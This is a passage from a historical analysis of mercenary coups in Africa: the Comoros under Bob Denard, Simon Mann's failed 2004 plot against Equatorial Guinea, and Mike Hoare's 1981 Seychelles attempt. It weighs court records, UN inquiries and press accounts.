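On 30 November 1987 another group tried to free political prisoners from one of the guard's camps. The guard stopped them and made arrests. A week later three of the plotters escaped at four in the morning, and their pursuers shot them dead. The guard gave this account in a confidential report, stressing that families received the bodies for burial and could see that the other prisoners were unharmed. By then, opponents of the regime were accusing the guard of torture. Bruyere-Ostells dates the break between the mercenaries and part of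 the population to this episode, and adds that the Europeans' everyday arrogance made the break worse.

### The backers withdraw

The French and South African governments lost interest at about the same time. As the Cold War eased, France became less concerned with the Mozambique Channel and more concerned about bad publicity over the mercenaries. South Africa reached a settlement over Angola and Namibia in 1988 and wanted better relations with France. It moved the guard's funding from the defence ministry to the foreign ministry and cut it, while the falling rand reduced the value of what remained.

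In September 1989 Paul Barril, a former French gendarmerie officer who had worked at the president's office, inspected the guard for Paris. He recommended dissolving it by 31 December, moving its Comorians into the gendarmerie and sending the Europeans home. In November France and South Africa began working together to deprive the guard of money.

An internal report of 22 November 1989, found in Denard's papers, says that South Africa had decided a year earlier to purge the guard of its foreign officers "at the request of President Abdallah", who had made the same request to France. Abdallah could not dismiss his own bodyguards, so he turned to South Africa, which paid for them, and France, which tolerated them. Mobutu had faced a similar difficulty with his mercenaries in 1967. Abdallah died four days after the date of the report.

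### The death of Abdallah

He died in his office on the night of 26–27 November 1989. Three accounts of how it happened are in circulation.

According to Bruyere-Ostells, the mercenaries staged a fake attack on the palace to convince Abdallah that he still needed them, and one of them killed him during the discussion that followed. French prosecutors argued that Denard had ordered the killing because Abdallah was about to remove him.

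According to the second account, the regular army was responsible. Abdallah had just signed a decree ordering the guard to disarm the army when an officer burst into the office and shot him, also wounding Denard.

In a third account, Chapleau writes that the circumstances of Abdallah's death were never clearly established, but that one of his Comorian bodyguards apparently fired the shots while Denard and two of his officers were in the room.

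In May 1999, a French court tried Denard and one of his lieutenants for Abdallah's murder. Abdallah's family had dropped its suit a few days earlier, and the court acquitted both men for lack of evidence.

The internal report partly supports the motive alleged by the prosecution, because it shows that the guard's officers knew Abdallah wanted them gone. But his death was a disaster for them, because he alone made their presence lawful and they had no successor ready. The surviving evidence does not settle who shot him, but if the mercenaries were responsible, a bluff that went wrong fits the aftermath better than a planned murder.

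### Operation Oside, December 1989

After the killing, the guard still controlled Moroni, and nobody in the islands could remove it. The Comorian authorities asked France, which had the means, to do so. According to the CDEF record, the operation, code-named Oside, consisted mostly of preparation. The regional commander sent his plan to Paris on 4 December. From 7 December, troops, ships and helicopters gathered at Mayotte, close enough for Denard to know about them, until the force numbered nearly 1,400. This buildup was meant to persuade him that resistance would be hopeless.

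Denard negotiated. The fleet sailed for the main island on the night of 12 December, and two days later Paris confirmed that the landing would be a "soft" one. On 15 December French troops took over the airport and the guard's camps, after checking that the mercenaries had disarmed the sites as promised. Denard left for South Africa the same day with 22 of his men. Nobody was hurt. According to CDEF, Denard said the build-up at Mayotte had made up his mind.

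France kept the guard's Comorian soldiers but replaced their officers with a detachment of French instructors, who renamed the unit the Comorian Security Force and stayed until May 1991.

### The return of September 1995

Denard spent three years in South Africa and flew home in February 1993 to face trial over the Cotonou raid. His lawyer had told him to expect a few months in jail. Maurice Robert, who had run the SDECE's Africa section, told the court that Denard had always acted with at least an "amber light" from the intelligence services. He counted Cotonou among the operations that France tolerated and supported when they suited its interests. In April the court gave Denard a five-year suspended sentence. Although Robert testified for the defence, his testimony is better evidence of French complicity in the raid than anything in the papers Denard left at Cotonou airport.

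Said Mohamed Djohar had succeeded Abdallah in the Comoros, and his government had imprisoned Abdallah's sons and many former members of the guard. In his memoirs, *Corsaire de la République*, Denard (1998) says that friends of the opposition leader Mohamed Taki asked him to intervene, and that he agreed although his bail conditions forbade him to travel without telling the judge. The book needs to be read as a defence of his conduct, but it is the fullest account of the attempt from the attackers' side.

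Denard repeated his method of 1978. He bought an old cable-laying ship, renamed it *Vulcain*, and sailed round the Cape with about 30 men (33 in other accounts). They landed north of Moroni on the night of 27–28 September, where four local contacts were waiting. One party took the guard posts at Kandani, the guard's old camp, and another surrounded the president's residence, where Denard found Djohar in bed. According to the memoir, the capture was easy because the attackers knew the code name of the French officer in charge of the president's security. Djohar said in 2005 that this officer had known of the coup. By dawn only the radio station was holding out, and it fell after an assault in which one of Denard's Comorian allies died.

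Captain Ayouba Combo, a former member of the guard whom Denard had released from his cell, became head of a military committee and promised elections. About 300 Comorians took up arms for the new regime within days. Denard held President Djohar captive, but Djohar's ministers had taken refuge in the French embassy, a short drive away. The prime minister, Caabi el-Yachroutu, declared himself president and led a rival government under French protection. Denard telephoned Jacques Foccart, the veteran of French policy in Africa, several times a day. He says Foccart advised him to set up a directorate, as in 1978.

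### Operation Azalée, October 1995

According to Denard, France's prime minister, Alain Juppé, had twice said that France would not intervene. But within a week of the coup, France intervened with about 600 troops. CDEF says France was able to assemble the force in under 72 hours because it already had garrisons at Réunion, Mayotte and Djibouti.

French troops landed early on Wednesday 4 October. *Comoros Islands*, a page on a military enthusiast's website, describes commandos taking the main airport at Hahaya under heavy machine-gun fire, then the smaller airfield at Iconi, before gendarmes secured the embassy. Denard wrote that he had sworn never to have his men fire on French soldiers and had told them to ignore provocation. Some of the defenders evidently fired anyway. CDEF records one French soldier lightly wounded, two journalists hit by rebel fire, and five dead and about ten wounded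 on the other side.

Denard released Djohar a few hours after the landing and surrendered on the afternoon of 5 October. Deseret News' *Mercenary Who Took Over Comoros Islands Gives Up* (1995) describes his followers leaving the barracks in groups of ten, first the Comorians and then the foreigners, a mix of grizzled veterans and very young men. Before surrendering, he had invited some fifty journalists into the camp. CDEF complains that the reporters sympathized mainly with the "romantic hero Bob Denard".

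France removed the mercenaries but did not restore President Djohar to office. It flew him to Réunion, for medical treatment according to some reports. Denard says that Djohar had expected to resume office and boarded the aircraft under protest, and that France kept him on the island for five months. The Comorian authorities amnestied the local rebels within days. Taki, whose friends had asked for the coup, won the presidential election of March 1996. Denard took all this as proof that France had wanted Djohar gone. The evidence does not prove that, but France does seem to have been content to use the result of the coup, even though it had arrested the men who carried it out.

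### What the French courts found

Denard spent about ten months in prison and was released in July 1996. The trial over the 1995 coup did not open until 2006, when he had Alzheimer's disease. He and 26 others faced charges of belonging to a gang that conspired to commit a crime. They argued that they had acted with the tacit support of the French authorities. One defendant spoke of Foccart's many telephone calls to Denard, and another spoke of backing from senior officers in the DGSE (the SDECE until 1982).

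In June 2006 the court convicted Denard and gave him a five-year suspended sentence. It accepted that the French services had known of the plan and cited this as one reason for not imprisoning him, but held that their knowledge did not excuse the crime. A former head of French foreign intelligence had testified that the services used "parallel structures" such as Denard's for operations they could not carry out themselves. In July 2007 the appeal court changed the sentence to four years, three of them suspended. Denard was too ill to serve the remaining year and died that October.

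Neither court found that the French state had ordered the coup. The finding of foreknowledge is still serious, because France had a defence agreement with the Comoros and evidently did not warn its president.

### How far the success rested on consent

The landings of 1978 and 1995 were unusually similar. Denard led both, took the same sea route to the same town, met little resistance from the army, and had captured the president by morning. France accepted the result in 1978, and Denard stayed for eleven years, but in 1995 it sent troops, who forced him out a week after he landed.

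In 1978 Denard replaced a ruler who had broken with France with a former head of state who wanted good relations with it. In 1995 he could offer only a captain just freed from prison, while the prime minister claimed the presidency from inside the French embassy. Denard had therefore partly earned French consent in 1978 by installing a president Paris welcomed. By 1995 he also no longer had South African money.

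Soilih fell quickly because hardly anyone would defend him, not because foreign governments had consented to the coup. The raiders at Cotonou had firmer government backing and better weapons, but they failed because the garrison fought and the president was not where they expected him. Denard's two patrons, South Africa and France, mattered afterwards. South African money turned his landing party into a force that no Comorian rival could match. France could remove him whenever it chose, as it did in 1978, 1989 and 1995, and he stayed in the islands for eleven years only because it let him.

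## Keeping the plan secret: the 2004 Equatorial Guinea plot

French officials knew about Denard's landings in the Comoros in advance and did not warn the president Denard was about to overthrow. Simon Mann, a former officer in Britain's Special Air Service, had no such protection when he set out to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea in March 2004. At least three governments had heard of a plan five weeks earlier. Zimbabwean security officers arrested Mann and most of his men at Harare airport, more than 3,000 kilometres from their target.

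### The prize

Equatorial Guinea is a small country on the west coast of Central Africa, and its capital, Malabo, is on an island. Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, the first president. In 2004, Obiang's brother was head of national security. Oil companies found large reserves in the 1990s, and within a few years the country was sub-Saharan Africa's third-largest oil producer.

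The UN Human Rights Council's *Rapport du Groupe de travail sur l'utilisation de mercenaires* (2011), by experts who visited the country in 2010, concludes that the main motive for the plot was apparently control of the oil revenue. The government had deposited several hundred million dollars in oil revenue in one American bank, and a US Senate inquiry found that members of the government had misused some of the money. Anyone who seized power would gain the same access to these funds, and Human Rights Watch's *Well Oiled* calls political power in the country "a prize of unprecedented worth".

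The plotters meant to install Severo Moto, an opposition leader who lived in Madrid and called himself president of a government in exile. What he promised in return is uncertain, because the figures come from prosecutors and Equatorial Guinea's lawyers. Amnesty International's *A trial with too many flaws* (2005), based on observing the whole 2004 trial in Malabo, reports that the indictment described a contract between Moto and Mann worth $15 million. Prosecutors in Zimbabwe spoke of $1.8 million and oil rights.

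A third version comes from the civil case that Equatorial Guinea brought in London against Mann, Moto and others. The High Court judgment, *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd* (Davis, 2005), sets out the government's allegations without deciding whether they were true. The government alleged that in July 2003 Moto promised Mann a large sum of state money, well-paid work in the country and immunity from prosecution. No court could have enforced such a promise, so Mann would have had to rely on Moto's gratitude or keep armed men nearby. The offer of work suggests that he, like Denard, expected to stay.

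### The investors

Mann had no government to pay for the attempt, so he needed private money. The best-known evidence of its sources is the "wonga list", named after British slang for cash. According to the Mail & Guardian's *'Wonga list' reveals alleged backers of coup* (2004), the list put Mann's own contribution at $500,000 and credited Ely Calil, a Lebanese oil millionaire based in London, with raising $750,000. It credited four other businessmen with $500,000 each.

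These sums add up to $3.25 million, about what the Cotonou raid had cost, adjusted for inflation. Calil denied any knowledge of the plot. Three of the other four denied involvement, and the reporters could not reach the fourth. The Independent's *Young British accountant's 'Wonga List' preoccupies investigators* identified James Kershaw, who worked for Mann, as the keeper of the list.

The list alone is weak evidence against any individual on it, but there is better evidence that outside investors existed. Equatorial Guinea obtained records of Mann's company accounts in Guernsey, and the Privy Council noted in *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International & Ors* (Bingham and Hoffmann, 2006) that these records had identified some of those involved. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, admitted in a South African plea bargain that he had helped to charter a helicopter.

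### The plan

Mann's partner was Nick du Toit, a South African. Both had been involved in Executive Outcomes, a South African company that hired out soldiers to African governments in the 1990s. Du Toit arrived in Equatorial Guinea in July 2003 and set up a business in fishing, farming and air transport. The law required foreign firms to take local partners, and his main one was Armengol Ondo Nguema, the president's brother and security chief. The partnership gave the advance party excellent cover, but it also meant they were in business with the official responsible for uncovering plots like theirs.

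The government regarded 15 foreigners who were in the country by March 2004 as the advance party: eight South Africans, six Armenian aircrew and a German air-freight manager, Gerhard Merz. The Armenians' part in the plot is doubtful. According to Amnesty International, the indictment did not allege any role for them after the plotters had stopped using their aircraft.

The main force, about 70 men, would fly from South Africa. Most were veterans of 32 Battalion, a disbanded South African army unit made up largely of Angolans. According to the indictment, they would earn $3,000 a month. That was twice what ordinary recruits had earned for Cotonou, but worth less after inflation. They would collect their weapons in Harare from Zimbabwe Defence Industries, the state arms company. In the London case, the government listed 61 rifles, 20 light machine guns, ten rocket launchers and two mortars.

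Du Toit's men were to leave three cars at Malabo airport and guide the new arrivals to the presidency, two barracks and the central police station. According to the indictment, the attackers would kill Obiang, and Moto would land within half an hour. The government's lawyers in London said Moto was waiting for news in Mali, which is much more than half an hour's flight away. Du Toit said on state television the day after his arrest that the plan was to abduct Obiang and force him into exile in Spain, according to a March 2004 statement carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. He was a prisoner at the time, so his version is not necessarily more reliable than the indictment.

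### How the plan leaked

The first known leak came from the recruits. In November 2003 two former soldiers of 32 Battalion told Johann Smith, a former commander in South Africa's special forces, that du Toit had hired them for a coup. Smith was working with Obiang's government and had good reason to want it to survive. The Mail & Guardian's *Revealed* (2004), a story from the British newspaper *The Observer*, says Smith sent a report in December to a Pentagon official and two contacts in British intelligence. The Namibian's *Britain knew about plot* adds that he warned of two fishing trawlers the group had hired as a front.

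Smith sent a second report in January. It named many of the men and gave the date as mid-March, which he called "very realistic" because he knew the people involved.

Smith's account warrants caution because he gave his statement to Equatorial Guinea's lawyers after the country's security chief had ordered his detention, and because the British government said it had no record of his reports before May 2004. This does not necessarily contradict him, since he said he had written to his contacts' personal e-mail addresses. The January report also predicted a simultaneous attack on the neighbouring island state of São Tomé, which never happened, and someone inventing the report after the arrests would probably have left that out.

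In *Equatorial Guinea*, a ministerial statement to the British parliament, Symons (2004) says that on 29 January the Foreign Office received an intelligence report from another government, and that a third government had the same report. The next day the Spanish newspapers *El País* and *El Mundo* wrote that someone was planning a coup in Equatorial Guinea. A Foreign Office official went to see a man the report mentioned, who had formerly been connected with a British private military company, and told him that Britain opposed any coup. The man said he knew nothing about one.

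People close to Mann were also leaking information. His friend Nigel Morgan, a former British army officer living in South Africa, had close ties to South African intelligence. Morgan offered him Kershaw as an assistant, and Mann accepted. Kershaw passed information to Morgan, who used it in reports for intelligence agencies. Morgan later said that he had tried to talk Mann out of the plot, which he called "the worst kept secret in South Africa". The journalist Adam Roberts, who wrote a book about the affair, argues that Mann knew Morgan was informing on him and used him to find out whether the South African government would object. If Roberts is right, Mann wrongly took the government's silence as approval.

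The plotters made their first attempt in February. According to the indictment, the Armenians' Antonov cargo plane left Malabo on 17 February to pick up the 70 men at Ndola, in Zambia, and fly them to Harare to collect the weapons, then on to Malabo. The plane broke down at Ndola (or hit a bird, according to another account), and the men had to go home. They then had nearly three weeks to talk about what had happened, while Mann bought a Boeing 727 in the United States.

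The failed attempt in February may also have prompted South Africa to act. The historian R. W. Johnson thinks the country's intelligence services were too disorganised to stop that flight and that Morgan alerted President Thabo Mbeki afterwards. The journalist Peter Fabricius suggests that Mbeki let the second flight leave so that Zimbabwe could catch the men and make an example of them. Both may be right, since the government could have missed the first flight and still been ready for the second.

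Equatorial Guinea's lawyers told the High Court in London that Angola had passed on a warning on 5 March, and they claimed the cost of moving extra soldiers to Malabo from that date. If this is accurate, Mann had lost the element of surprise two days before his aircraft took off. The lawyers, who were trying to show that the president had been in danger, also said that there had been few troops on the island and that a surprise attack had "a realistic prospect of success". The lack of troops explains why the warning mattered so much.

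### The arrests in Harare and Malabo

On Sunday 7 March the Boeing picked up 64 men at Polokwane, in northern South Africa, and flew to Harare, where Mann was waiting with two companions. The crew told the airport authorities that the plane had no passengers. South Africa had already alerted security officers, who boarded at about 7.30 p.m. and found the men. Amnesty International counted 67 people arrested on the aircraft, including the pilots, and three more elsewhere at the airport.

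The aircraft was almost certainly not "full of weapons", although the UN Human Rights Council's experts describe it that way. Amnesty International found no sign of weapons on board, and even Equatorial Guinea's lawyers said the arrests came before anyone could load the weapons. The indictment does list wire-cutters, a map of Malabo, and black clothing like that of Obiang's guards. The men said they were going to the Democratic Republic of Congo to guard a mine, and that the arms were for that job. Months later, in mitigation at his trial, Mann said it was a diamond mine, but nobody ever identified it.

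In Malabo the next morning, one of du Toit's business partners told him to go to the police station about his passport, and the police arrested him there. Soldiers took most of the others from their shared house that evening and found no weapons. The indictment's account of the last two nights is muddled. According to the indictment, du Toit's men left the cars at the airport on 6 March, a day too early, and Mann telephoned at 11.30 p.m. on 7 March to cancel the operation, but he had been arrested four hours before that.

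### Why secrecy failed

Mann's plan required many people to keep quiet for a long time. If 100 people know a secret and each has only a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 37 per cent. Denard reduced this risk in 1978 by putting his men on a ship for a month, where they could not tell outsiders. Mann's recruits lived at home in South Africa until they flew, and after the February attempt they went home again.

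Relying on private investors made the plot even harder to keep secret. Mann had to approach wealthy people, and any who refused could still tell others. Tracking the money also required records, and one of the people who kept them was reporting to Morgan.

The recruits came from a small group of veterans who knew one another, so du Toit could find experienced men quickly. It also meant that Smith could easily hear about the plan and recognise the names. South Africa had restricted mercenary work by law in 1998, so its intelligence services had reason to watch such men. According to sources quoted in the Mail & Guardian, those services had detailed information on the plotters, including Mann.

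The stop in Harare gave Zimbabwe's government the chance to end the operation by detaining the whole force while the men sat unarmed in an aircraft. The Cotonou raiders had also changed aircraft and loaded weapons in a third country, Gabon, but its president was almost certainly one of their backers. Mann had only a commercial deal with a Zimbabwean state-owned arms company.

A government sponsor might have solved several of these problems by supplying money, weapons and a safe airfield. It might also have kept any warnings to itself, as France had done for Denard. Mann failed because the governments best placed to stop him had no interest in his success.

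### The trials

The Zimbabwean court convicted 67 men of immigration offences and acquitted two, but tried no one for planning a coup. The 67 received sentences of 12 to 18 months, which an appeal later shortened. Mann received seven years for trying to buy weapons, reduced to four on appeal. In August 2004, in the Kaunda case, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to order the government to seek the men's return.

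The Malabo trial of du Toit and the others ran from August to November 2004, with a break of more than two months. The court sentenced du Toit to 34 years in prison and convicted Moto in his absence. Amnesty International concluded that the trial was unfair and that the prosecution had presented no evidence in court to support the charges. The case relied on statements that some defendants said they had made under torture. The defendants did not see a lawyer until three days before the trial, and most of the foreigners had signed statements in Spanish, which they did not understand. The South Africans' interpreter was arrested and became a co-defendant. Guards kept the foreign prisoners handcuffed and shackled day and night.

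Merz died in prison nine days after his arrest. The government said the cause was cerebral malaria, but Amnesty International's *Equatorial Guinea alleged coup plotters trial seriously flawed* reports that two defendants told the court they had seen him die from torture.

Zimbabwe handed Mann over to Equatorial Guinea at the start of February 2008, while his lawyers were still trying to appeal. A court in Malabo sentenced him that July to 34 years. He had cooperated from the start and said he had been treated well. Six Equatorial Guineans were tried with him, though their case seemed unrelated to his. When they withdrew their statements, saying they had made them under torture, the attorney general asked the court to add 20 years to their sentences.

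Obiang pardoned Mann, du Toit and other South Africans in November 2009. The UN experts noted a press report the following year that Obiang had hired Mann as an adviser, and objected that this would hardly hold mercenaries to account. Mann died of a heart attack in London on 8 May 2025, aged 72.

The English courts never tried the conspiracy claim. In *Mbasogo, President of the State of Equatorial Guinea and Another v Logo* (2006), the Court of Appeal (Clarke, Dyson and Moses) held that Equatorial Guinea was trying to recover the costs of defending itself, and that a foreign court will not enforce such a claim because defence is a function of government. The House of Lords began hearing a further appeal but stopped in February 2008 because Equatorial Guinea would not let Mann meet his lawyers, according to The Times' *Lords refuse to continue hearing case against Simon Mann* (2008).

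Evidence besides the Malabo confessions leaves little doubt that the plot was real. Two of the men arrested in Harare and the pilot due to fly Moto to Malabo pleaded guilty in South Africa to offences connected with the coup. Moto called the plot "complete fiction" in 2004 but said in 2008 that he had hired Mann. Mann published a memoir, *Cry Havoc*, in 2011, when he was free and no longer had to please his jailers.

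### What Spain and Britain did

The case against Spain rests on where Moto lived, on naval movements and on du Toit's word. The Mail & Guardian reported that a Spanish frigate carried 500 elite troops who had reportedly been told they were heading for Equatorial Guinea. It also quoted du Toit telling the court in Malabo that Spain would recognise a Moto government, but he was a prisoner and his claim was at best second-hand. A foreign ministry spokeswoman denied there had been any ship, whereas the foreign minister, Ana Palacio, described a mission of "cooperation". The contradiction is suspicious, but it does not show that Spain had agreed to support the plotters.

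The British government had advance warning of the plot but was slow to admit it. In August 2004 the Foreign Office told *The Observer* that it had not known a coup was going to happen. In November Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, acknowledged the January report. Symons defended the August answer as correct, apparently because a report of preparations was not the same as knowledge that a coup would take place. But Oborne reported in *The Spectator* that a Foreign Office official had privately written to apologise for misleading *The Observer*.

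Symons said Britain had not warned Obiang because the government that supplied the report had forbidden Britain to pass it on, the report was inconclusive, and the rumours were already in the Spanish press. These reasons are plausible, but Britain had taken the report seriously enough to approach a possible participant and review its plans for evacuating British citizens. It could have asked the supplier for permission to warn Obiang, and Symons did not say that it had. Mann later alleged that British politicians had tacitly approved the plot. No court has upheld this, and a government that wanted the coup would have had little reason to send an official to discourage it.

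### The alleged attempt of 2017

Equatorial Guinea said it had stopped another mercenary coup in late December 2017. In the government's account, fighters from Chad, Sudan and the Central African Republic entered the country to attack Obiang at his palace near his home town, Mongomo. Security forces intercepted them at Ebebiyín, near the borders with Cameroon and Gabon, and killed one. The government blamed opposition parties and arrested party members, one of whom died in custody.

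The main support from outside the government is Cameroon's report that it had arrested 38 armed men near the border, including a former Chadian general. The report makes it likely that some armed group existed, but it does not show who hired the group or what it intended. Some analysts suspect a feud within the ruling elite over Obiang's plan for his son to succeed him, while others think the government invented the plot.

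Obiang's record makes either suspicion reasonable. By 2005, Amnesty International had documented more than a dozen alleged coup attempts under his rule. Arrests and torture usually followed, and the allegations were seldom supported by evidence in court. After gunfire at the presidential palace in February 2009, his government blamed Nigerian mercenaries and convicted seven Nigerian fishermen and traders. It also brought four Equatorial Guinean exiles back from Benin, tried them before a military court in August 2010 and executed them within hours of the verdict.

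## Getting men and weapons in: the 1981 Seychelles attempt

Unlike Simon Mann, Mike Hoare got his men into the country they meant to attack. On the afternoon of 25 November 1981 he landed in the Seychelles with 43 others, most with a rifle in their luggage. Nearly all had cleared customs when an officer spotted one of the guns. The mercenaries held the airport for a few hours and then escaped to South Africa on a hijacked airliner.

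The Seychelles, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean, earned about 70 per cent of its foreign exchange from tourism. Exiled supporters of James Mancham, the president France-Albert René had overthrown in 1977, wanted to return him to power.

A commission of diplomats from Ireland, Japan and Panama investigated the attack. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Commission of Inquiry* (1982) draws on the commission's visits to the Seychelles, Swaziland and South Africa and its questioning of the seven prisoners held in the Seychelles. The Council's *Supplementary Report of the Security Council Commission of Inquiry* (1982) draws on the records of the trials in the Seychelles and South Africa. The commission never got to question Hoare. His evidence in court is the main source for the planning, but the judge who heard it had "little or no belief in any unsupported statement"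 he made.

### From $5 million to $320,000

Hoare testified that one of Mancham's former ministers approached him in September 1977. Hoare spent six days in the islands and estimated that a coup would cost $5 million, about five times the cash budget for Bob Denard's raid on Cotonou that January. The exiles could not raise even $3 million. By 1981 Hoare had cut the budget to $500,000. He said the exiles then told him they had raised $400,000 but gave him only $320,000. Paul Chow, one of their leaders, told the UN Security Council commission that Hoare had received the whole $400,000, and nobody has explained the difference.

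Hoare dealt with the shortage partly by deferring wages. An ordinary recruit got 1,000 rand in cash (then about $1,000), with a promise of 10,000 more if the coup succeeded. Hoare himself was to get 100,000 rand, his deputy Tullio Moneta 50,000, and other officers 20,000 to 30,000. Two of the men testified that the new government would pay these sums, which came to well over half a million dollars for a force of about fifty. In effect, the exiles would be paying the men from the Seychelles treasury.

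Hoare said he needed men "motivated by something other than money". Some recruits talked about fighting Marxism, but Roger England was unemployed, and Aubrey Brooks had lost his printing business and needed capital to start another.

Recruitment also fell short of the plan. Hoare said he had wanted 73 South African soldiers, but that military intelligence wanted no more than 15. At a meeting in late October an army major, Willie Ward, promised to find 70 men from his own unit, but a few days later the army sent him away on an operation. Hoare instead recruited part-time soldiers from 2 Reconnaissance Commando, an elite South African unit, and former Rhodesian soldiers who met on Thursday nights at a hotel in Durban. One of the part-timers forged call-up papers so that others could get time off work.

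### How the rifles ended up in the luggage

Hoare first planned to send the weapons by sea. Martin Dolinschek, an officer in South Africa's National Intelligence Service (NIS) who was helping him, suggested hiding them on a yacht. The yacht would have cost 150,000 rand and its skipper wanted another 40,000, together about three-fifths of all the money Hoare received. Hoare testified that he had to abandon one plan after another because of the expense. But he also said he had dropped one plan to ship the equipment "for other reasons", so expense may not have been the only reason.

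The men never trained as a unit. According to one recruit, Hoare was still saying on 28 October that they would train for a week at an army base and then enter the Seychelles in groups of three or four over several days. On 8 November he told them that the base was no longer available and that they would all fly in together through Swaziland.

Hoare had assured the recruits that the weapons would already be on the islands. Chris de Jager, a member of the Reconnaissance Commando, left the group at its last stop in South Africa when he learned that he would have to smuggle in a rifle himself. Jeremiah Puren, an old comrade of Hoare's from the Congo, said he found out too late to withdraw. He refused to carry a gun and took a bag of beach toys instead.

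Bernard Carey made a trial run on 31 October, flying in with Hoare's brother-in-law, Robert Sims, and Sims's partner, Susan Ingle, to see how strict the customs inspection was. By 22 November the advance party of eight men and one woman had brought in nine rifles. An officer had checked Dolinschek's bag without finding the gun.

These successes were less reassuring than they must have seemed. If each bag had a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the chance of all the bags getting through would be nearly two in three for nine bags, but about one in eight for forty. The earlier travellers had also arrived in small groups, so a discovery would have exposed a few people at most. The main party was travelling as a single tour group, so finding one gun would cast suspicion on every bag.

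### Through Swaziland to the customs hall

The men posed as the Ancient Order of Froth Blowers, a drinking club bringing toys to handicapped children. The name came from a London society defunct for decades. Peter Duffy, a press photographer who had fought in the Congo, acted as tour leader and said the cover was Dolinschek's idea. A Johannesburg travel agent sold them a two-week package for 70,000 rand in cash, more than a fifth of Hoare's money. The agent told the UN Security Council commission that nothing about the booking had struck him as unusual.

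Early on 25 November the party crossed into Swaziland by bus. The border guards did not open the luggage, because the government had stopped searching tour groups after tourists complained about delays. The airport X-rayed only cabin baggage. Ground staff noticed that the group's bags all weighed about the same, but let them through.

The plane landed on Mahé, the main island, at about 5.30 p.m. Most of the men had gone through customs and their bags were on the hotel buses when an officer, Vincent Pillay, saw a gun through the torn lining of one of the last bags. The airport police ordered the buses to wait so that they could search everything. The men pulled out their rifles, assembled them and opened fire. A bullet hit a police sergeant in the shoulder. Johan Fritz, a young member of the Reconnaissance Commando, died in the shooting, and the police could not establish who had shot him.

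### The fight at the airport

An army camp stood next to the airport, and a security officer managed to telephone the police and the military. Hoare sent England, Brooks and two other members of the advance party to keep the soldiers from leaving the camp. The soldiers fired on them, wounding Brooks in the leg and Charles Dukes in the arm, and the four retreated. Hoare later went to the camp with more men but came back without taking it.

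His men took the terminal and the control tower. They held about 70 people hostage, some of whom later described their captors as panic-stricken and disorganised. The government had imposed a curfew from 7 p.m., and the army had vehicles on the runway. At about 8 p.m. an armoured car tried to enter the airport and got stuck under fire. Three of its crew surrendered. Their commander, Second Lieutenant David Antat, stayed inside, and soldiers found him shot dead beside the vehicle the next day.

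Hoare telephoned the Royal Swazi captain at his hotel and asked him to fly the group out. The captain refused, and gunfire had disabled his aircraft, the airline's only one.

Air India flight 224, on its way from Salisbury (now Harare) to Bombay with 65 passengers and 14 crew, was due that night. Maurice Loustau-Lalanne, the acting director of civil aviation, had taken over in the control tower from a controller in shock. When the army's fire drove the mercenaries out of the tower, he put a metal dustbin over his head against the falling glass. He got through to police headquarters at about 9.45 p.m. and asked what to do about the flight, but got no answer. The mercenaries then returned. He repeatedly urged them to divert the aircraft, but one of them took over the radio and guided it in to land, forcing him to supply the technical details.

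Soldiers fired flares to warn the pilot off. He told the commission that he had not noticed any warning, and that below a certain height he could not have broken off the landing safely. He landed at about 10.45 p.m., clipping an army vehicle with a wing flap.

Hoare offered by telephone to let the airliner leave if the army stopped firing and cleared the runway. He made the captain repeat the offer to the police without mentioning that the mercenaries intended to be on board. The authorities agreed in order to protect the passengers and the hostages. The aircraft took off for Durban at about 1.30 a.m. with 45 mercenaries and Fritz's body.

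The mercenaries left behind only seven people: Puren, Dolinschek, Carey, England, Brooks, Sims and Ingle. Carey had given up his place on the plane to look for the wounded Brooks. The government did not know how many attackers remained, and the army kept firing at the airport into the morning. The hostages fled at 9 a.m. Puren hid in the hills for 17 days before surrendering.

### Why one discovery was enough

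Hoare had not planned to fight that day. Shortly before the shooting began, he told Dolinschek that his men were "a bunch of drunkards" and that the coup would have to wait until Thursday. The Seychelles defence minister believed the plotters meant to catch the country's leaders together at a regular meeting. One group was to take State House and army headquarters, another the radio station, and a third the airport and the camp beside it. The plotters would then play a recording of Mancham announcing his return.

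When Pillay saw the gun, the attackers were all at the airport and René was elsewhere, still in control of the radio station, the telephones and the army. Hoare's men had lost the surprise their plan depended on, and there were too few of them to fight their way across the island to the capital. The airport was of little use to them without an aircraft.

The plan also relied on local help that did not exist. The exiles had promised a resistance force of 400. At a meeting a week before the attack, they also spoke of 30 to 35 helpers in white shirts and said 95 per cent of the population wanted Mancham back. Hoare told Carey, "you won't hear a shot fired". No helpers are known to have joined the fight, and the soldiers at the camp fired on the attackers. Part of the army mutinied against René nine months later, so some soldiers did have grievances, but they did not use the foreign gunmen's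 arrival to act on them.

Hoare had little backup if the coup failed. At one stage he had planned to hire a large aircraft to bring in the new government, and it could also have carried his men away. Chow said that on the day of the attack he was in Nairobi with other exiles, who intended to charter a small executive aircraft but had not signed a contract. Kenya denied any involvement, and the UN commission made no finding against it because every claim of Kenyan involvement could be traced to Hoare.

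Even if the last bag had passed customs, about fifty men with rifles would still have faced an army with armoured vehicles. Their chances would have been better the next day, especially if they had caught René, but Hoare's confidence was based on the exiles' promises.

The Cotonou raiders had avoided customs by arriving in their own aircraft, and Denard by landing on a beach in the Comoros. Hoare's route was cheaper, but it took his men through customs, one of the few places where even a weak state routinely checks people and their belongings, and there was a garrison next door.

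### What the inquiries could prove about South Africa

The strongest evidence of South African involvement is the delivery of the weapons. On 6 October a sergeant major from the South African Defence Force brought crates of Hungarian and Romanian rifles to Hoare's house in a civilian lorry. Hoare signed a receipt, which the court saw. He had told Dolinschek he bought the guns from a Saudi arms dealer, and the Seychelles police at first believed this. The judge concluded that the delivery followed Hoare's contacts with two brigadiers in military intelligence, but found no evidence that the brigadiers had helped with recruitment, transport or pay, or that they knew the date of the attack.

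In December 1981 the prime minister, P. W. Botha, said that his government had not initiated, approved or known of the attempt. On 29 July 1982, two days after the verdict, he admitted that Hoare had asked NIS officials for help, that they had referred him to the Defence Force, and that its personnel had given him weapons, ammunition and radios. Botha maintained that all this was unauthorised and that the cabinet had known nothing about it.

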